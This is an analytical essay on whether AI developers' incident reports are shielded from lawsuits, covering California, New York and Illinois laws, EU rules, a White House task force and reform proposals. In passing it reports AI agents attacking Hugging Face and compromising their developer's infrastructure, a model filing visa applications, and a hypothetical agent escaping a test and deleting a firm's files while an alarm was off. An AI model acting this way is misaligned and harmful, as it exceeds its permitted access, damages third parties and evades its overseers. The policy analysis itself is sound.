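An AI developer that reports an incident to an American state can usually expect the state to keep the report from the public, but not to keep it out of a lawsuit. Existing laws therefore do little to ease the fear McGregor describes, that plaintiffs will use a company's own records against it.

Journalists and competitors can ask the government for its copy of a developer's incident report, regulators can use the report to start an investigation, and people the AI has harmed can demand it in discovery. Customers and investors may lose confidence if they hear about the report from any of these sources.

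### What the state laws keep confidential

SB 53, California's law for developers of the most powerful ("frontier") AI models, has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The reports let the government monitor and respond to dangerous new capabilities, according to the text of the law (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

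SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's Public Records Act, according to the California Legislature's digest, so a journalist cannot get one through a public records request. The state's emergency office or attorney general may still share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must consider the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 also doesn't stop the attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI, from using a report against the company that filed it.

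A public-records exemption limits what the government must give to anyone who asks, but it is not a privilege that shields a report in a lawsuit. California's Public Records Act expressly preserves litigants' discovery rights. A plaintiff rarely needs the state's copy anyway, because the developer has its own, along with the drafts and messages behind it. In court, the report would usually count as the developer's own statement, so the hearsay rule would not exclude it.

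The exemption may also be narrower than it looks, because it covers reports of a "critical safety incident". California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI. If OpenAI had reported the attack to the state anyway, it could not have been sure that the exemption applied, although trade secret protections might have covered parts of the report. Developers therefore have the least certainty about whether purely voluntary reports are protected.

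New York's RAISE Act exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

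In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) read the Act as letting a developer distinguish what was within its control from what third parties did. That could help the developer argue in court that someone else was to blame, but it wouldn't keep the report from the jury.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, using much the same template as California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It too takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's official synopsis, *IL SB0315*, lists an exemption from freedom of information requests and protection for whistleblowers. It also states that the law creates no private right of action, so private parties cannot sue a developer simply for breaking SB 315. Someone injured by the developer's AI can still sue for negligence and ask for the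 report in that lawsuit.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

California and New York will also publish anonymous summaries of the incidents, with New York starting in 2028. Anonymity may not protect a developer's reputation very well, because so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which company a summary describes.

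### Europe's confidentiality rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, as GovAI notes.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to respect the confidentiality of what they receive, especially trade secrets and other confidential business information. They can still exchange information with other authorities and issue warnings. The article doesn't prevent the Commission from investigating or fining a developer because of what the developer reported.

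European developers have less reason to fear discovery, since most European courts give each side much less access to the other's documents than American courts do. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will widen that access somewhat for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, including software and AI. Once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but it must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

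| Where the report might go | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Exempt, though Illinois exempts only specified information | Officials must protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Regulators | They receive the report, and no general promise of leniency comes with it | They receive the report and can investigate or fine the developer |
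| Private lawsuits | The public-records exemptions do not keep it out of discovery or court | Confidentiality binds officials, but a court may order the company to disclose evidence |
| Customers and investors | Protected only while the report stays confidential | Protected only while the report stays confidential |

California could still change how its system works in practice, for example by having its emergency office design a form that doesn't ask developers to speculate about fault. But the office could not promise to keep the form out of court, because in California only a statute can create a privilege. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

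### The White House's warning and its offer

The federal government has moved from warning companies to offering some of them leniency. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Stan (2026) quotes the warning in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

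The task force adopted its charter at a meeting in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models.

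In November the task force took a different tone. On the 12th, members discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report cyberattacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

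The task force urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" if they voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to a newsletter by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that was summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The task force also called for clearer and less duplicative reporting rules.

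It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI developers. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software company Emergent, describes the advice as a reversal of October's threats and as relief for AI companies. But the think tank's newsletter describes it as limiting liability for companies *affected by* AI-driven cyberattacks, and the Reuters story mentions legal protection only for critical infrastructure. On that reading, the task force didn't reverse itself, because it threatened companies whose models cause incidents and offered leniency to companies that suffer them.

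OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which would have a good case for leniency as a victim. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so OpenAI could describe itself as a victim too, though regulators might not accept that.

Even on the more generous reading, the advice leaves most of a developer's legal risk in place:

- Agencies can decline to follow it, because it is a recommendation.
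- State officials can still sue. California sued OpenAI four days after the November meeting.
- Private plaintiffs can still sue. Four organisations sued five AI developers on the day of the meeting.
- Federal prosecutors can still bring charges. On 3 December the Department of Justice issued guidance that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI but would investigate and prosecute misconduct, according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

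The 12-month period is also a problem. If a company reports an incident in the second month, it is unclear whether an agency can use the report in the fourteenth. A cautious lawyer would want a written promise that protection lasts for as long as anyone can bring a case over the incident.

Federal protection for sharing information about cyberattacks has a similar weakness. The liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again. Banks, utilities and other industries want them extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Constantin predicts that without the law, companies' lawyers will get "a veto over the threat feeds" (2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Hospitals hesitated to rely on even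 a permanent federal privilege, and companies have more reason to doubt a protection that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

For now, companies largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script*.

### Proposals that would go further

The proposals for changing this differ in what they would protect and whom.

GovAI's research paper is mainly about investigation. It argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. For example, OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation.

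An outside investigation would produce a more trustworthy account than a developer's own, but plaintiffs would want to use that account in lawsuits. In American aviation, federal law bars anyone suing for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, which contain its conclusions about the cause. Plaintiffs can still use the factual reports of its investigators. An AI investigation board could work the same way, with its findings of fact open to everyone but its conclusions about the cause barred from use in suits for damages.

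*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents and a safe harbour for outside researchers who test models in good faith. The legislature cited the report in SB 53 and adopted incident reporting, but not the safe harbour. That omission looks more important after 2026, when independent researchers discovered some of the incidents before developers disclosed them. Protecting researchers would also make it riskier for a developer to stay silent, since someone else would be more likely to find the incident.

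Illinois's SB 3444, a separate bill from SB 315, would go well beyond protecting incident reports. A developer that had published its safety plans would not be liable for certain large-scale disasters involving its models, unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, which remains a proposal. Under such a law, a victim who knew exactly what had happened and proved that the developer was careless could still lose the case.

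### Choosing what to protect

A hypothetical case shows the choices lawmakers would face. During a test, a developer's AI agent gets onto the internet and deletes the client files of a small accounting firm. The developer's logs record every command. Two days later, an engineer notices and writes a report for the regulator. She gives the times and the number of files deleted, and says her team made a mistake by switching off an alarm that would have caught the agent. The accounting firm then sues the developer.

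#### The report or the facts

If the law protected the underlying facts, the firm could not use the logs or ask the engineer whether the alarm was on, so it might lose a case it deserved to win. If the law protected only the report, the firm could do both, but it could not show the jury the engineer's written admission that the team had made a mistake.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 keeps a company's report to the federal government, and any documents created solely to prepare it, out of discovery and out of evidence. Plaintiffs can still obtain records that the company made for any other reason. The Act also generally stops governments from taking enforcement action based on information obtained only from the report. It covers cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies, so it would not protect most reports about an AI model's behaviour, but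 lawmakers could copy its wording.

Because of the word "solely", the engineer's explanation may lose its protection if she writes one document for both the regulator and her colleagues, who need it to prevent another escape. Hospitals had this problem when courts ruled that the federal privilege did not cover reports that state law also required. A developer might respond by writing a frank report for the regulator and a vague one for its engineers, leaving them without the explanation they need. A better law would protect the analysis in a safety report even if the company also used it to fix the problem.

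#### A privilege or a use restriction

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether plaintiffs may read the report. A privilege would keep it from the accounting firm's lawyers entirely, while a use restriction might let them read it but would bar them from presenting it as evidence.

The difference could be large for AI incidents, because an agent can produce more logs than a lawyer could read. With the report, the firm's lawyers would know where to look in them.

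Suppose the firm's claim is worth $10 million, and the firm has a 40% chance of winning if there is no report and a 70% chance if the jury sees one. Writing the report adds $3 million to what the developer can expect to pay. A privilege would remove all of that. Under a use restriction, the firm's lawyers might read about the alarm in the report and then use the computer settings to prove it was off, which might give them a 60% chance. The report would still add $2 million to the developer's expected payment, so the use restriction would remove only a third of the reason to stay silent.

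A fine for failing to report might be too small to persuade the developer to report. The maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, less than the $2 million that the report would cost even with a use restriction. Punitive damages for concealment might persuade the developer, but only if it thought someone would find out.

#### Deadlines

Protecting only prompt reports would give developers a reason to report quickly, but the rule would have to specify when the deadline starts. Developers disclosed many of the 2026 incidents weeks or months after they occurred, according to The Express Tribune. A deadline that ran from the date of the incident would deny protection to a developer that had just discovered an old incident, and might discourage developers from searching their records.

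A deadline that ran from discovery would avoid this, but the developer would supply the discovery date and could choose a convenient one. That would be harder if the deadline ran from when the developer knew or should have known of the incident, as the aviation safe harbour does with violations.

Reporting quickly also makes mistakes more likely. Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack seem to have got the agents' main motive wrong. Lawmakers could ask for a brief notice within 72 hours and a full report later, and give both legal protection.

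#### Concealment

The engineer's manager might delete the sentence about the alarm before sending the report. Few people would then want the law to protect the developer. But if any omission cancelled the protection, plaintiffs would look for one in every report, and a developer could never be sure in advance that its report would be protected. Its lawyers would then advise it to write as little as possible.

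A narrower rule would withdraw protection only for deliberate falsehoods, deliberate omissions of important facts, or destruction of evidence. A judge could read the report privately to decide whether the rule applied. The developer would lose its protection because of the manager's deletion, but not because of an honest mistake about the agent's motive.

A rule that kept incident reports out of lawsuits would protect the company, but an engineer who reported an incident would still need something like the whistleblower provisions in state laws to protect her from retaliation by her manager.

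### The case for victims

Critics of legal protection argue that it weakens the claims of injured people and gives companies less reason to be careful. A developer that can report its failures without consequences might decide that preventing them is not worth the expense. Victims would be worse off under a system that is supposed to help everyone, and they would have no say in it.

Supporters reply that a use restriction still lets the accounting firm try to prove the facts by obtaining the logs and questioning the engineer under oath. The firm loses only the use of the report, which the developer might never have written without the protection. If so, the firm is no worse off in court, and other companies may be safer because the regulator knows about the alarm.

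The reply is a good one, but it weakens the case for protection more than supporters usually admit. If the firm can prove its case just as easily without the report, the developer has nearly as much to fear as before, and the protection won't lead it to write one. If the protection does greatly reduce the developer's legal risk, that is probably partly because victims lose claims they would otherwise have won. A use restriction can still be worthwhile when developers fear the report more than the facts, for example because they overestimate how much a frank sentence would sway a jury.

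The reply also depends on victims knowing that an AI harmed them. The accounting firm might think its own software had failed. If the police question someone because of a false tip from an AI model, that person may never learn where the tip came from. Such people can't ask for logs they don't know exist, and a confidential report to a regulator would not help them.

Lawmakers could deal with this by protecting a report only if the developer also tells the people and companies affected what happened. The notice would have to say that the developer's agent had deleted the files, and when, but it could leave out the engineer's opinion about the alarm. This condition would make some developers less willing to report, but it would answer the most serious objection to protecting reports. It would also stop developers from reporting an incident solely to hide it from the victim, as some experts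 suspect American hospitals of doing.

Developers might accept the condition more readily than one might expect. OpenAI has said it notified affected organisations about its incidents, though it had not made all of them public.

### What developers can do under present law

Developers can write useful reports without new laws. The simplest step is to keep a factual log of each incident separate from legal advice. The log would record when the incident happened, which model was involved, what it did, which safeguards were on, and whom the developer told. Engineers would write it for other engineers, assuming that a plaintiff may one day read it. Lawyers would assess the developer's liability in a separate document, which attorney-client privilege would normally protect.

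With this approach, a company gives up on keeping the log secret, but it couldn't make an ordinary engineering record privileged by copying in a lawyer anyway. In return, its engineers get the kind of complete account that lawyers have sometimes withheld from technical staff after data breaches.

The log should state precisely what happened. "The agent sent 412 commands to an outside server while the alarm was off" is more useful and less damaging than "the team was reckless". But it would be a mistake for a developer to ban words such as "dangerous", as General Motors did.

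Developers can also rely on some existing rules of evidence. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or the product defective. The accounting firm could not use the developer's decision to turn the alarm back on as proof that it had been careless. Many courts don't extend this rule to the investigation that led to the repair, so the engineer's report has less protection than the new alarm setting. Rule 408 generally keeps settlement offers, and what people say while negotiating them, from being used to prove liability. A developer can therefore discuss compensation with a victim early, as hospitals with communication-and-resolution programmes do.

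A developer must not delete records to reduce its legal risk. Once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. A federal court can punish it for destroying electronic records to keep them from the other side, and in serious cases the judge can tell the jury to assume that the missing records were unfavourable to the developer.

A developer reporting to a regulator can state that the report is preliminary and does not admit fault. A US regulation already provides that a medical device maker's report to the FDA is not an admission that the device caused the harm. AI developers have no equivalent rule, so a court could give their disclaimer little weight. Lawmakers could add such a rule to the state laws with almost no harm to victims, who could still use everything else in the report.
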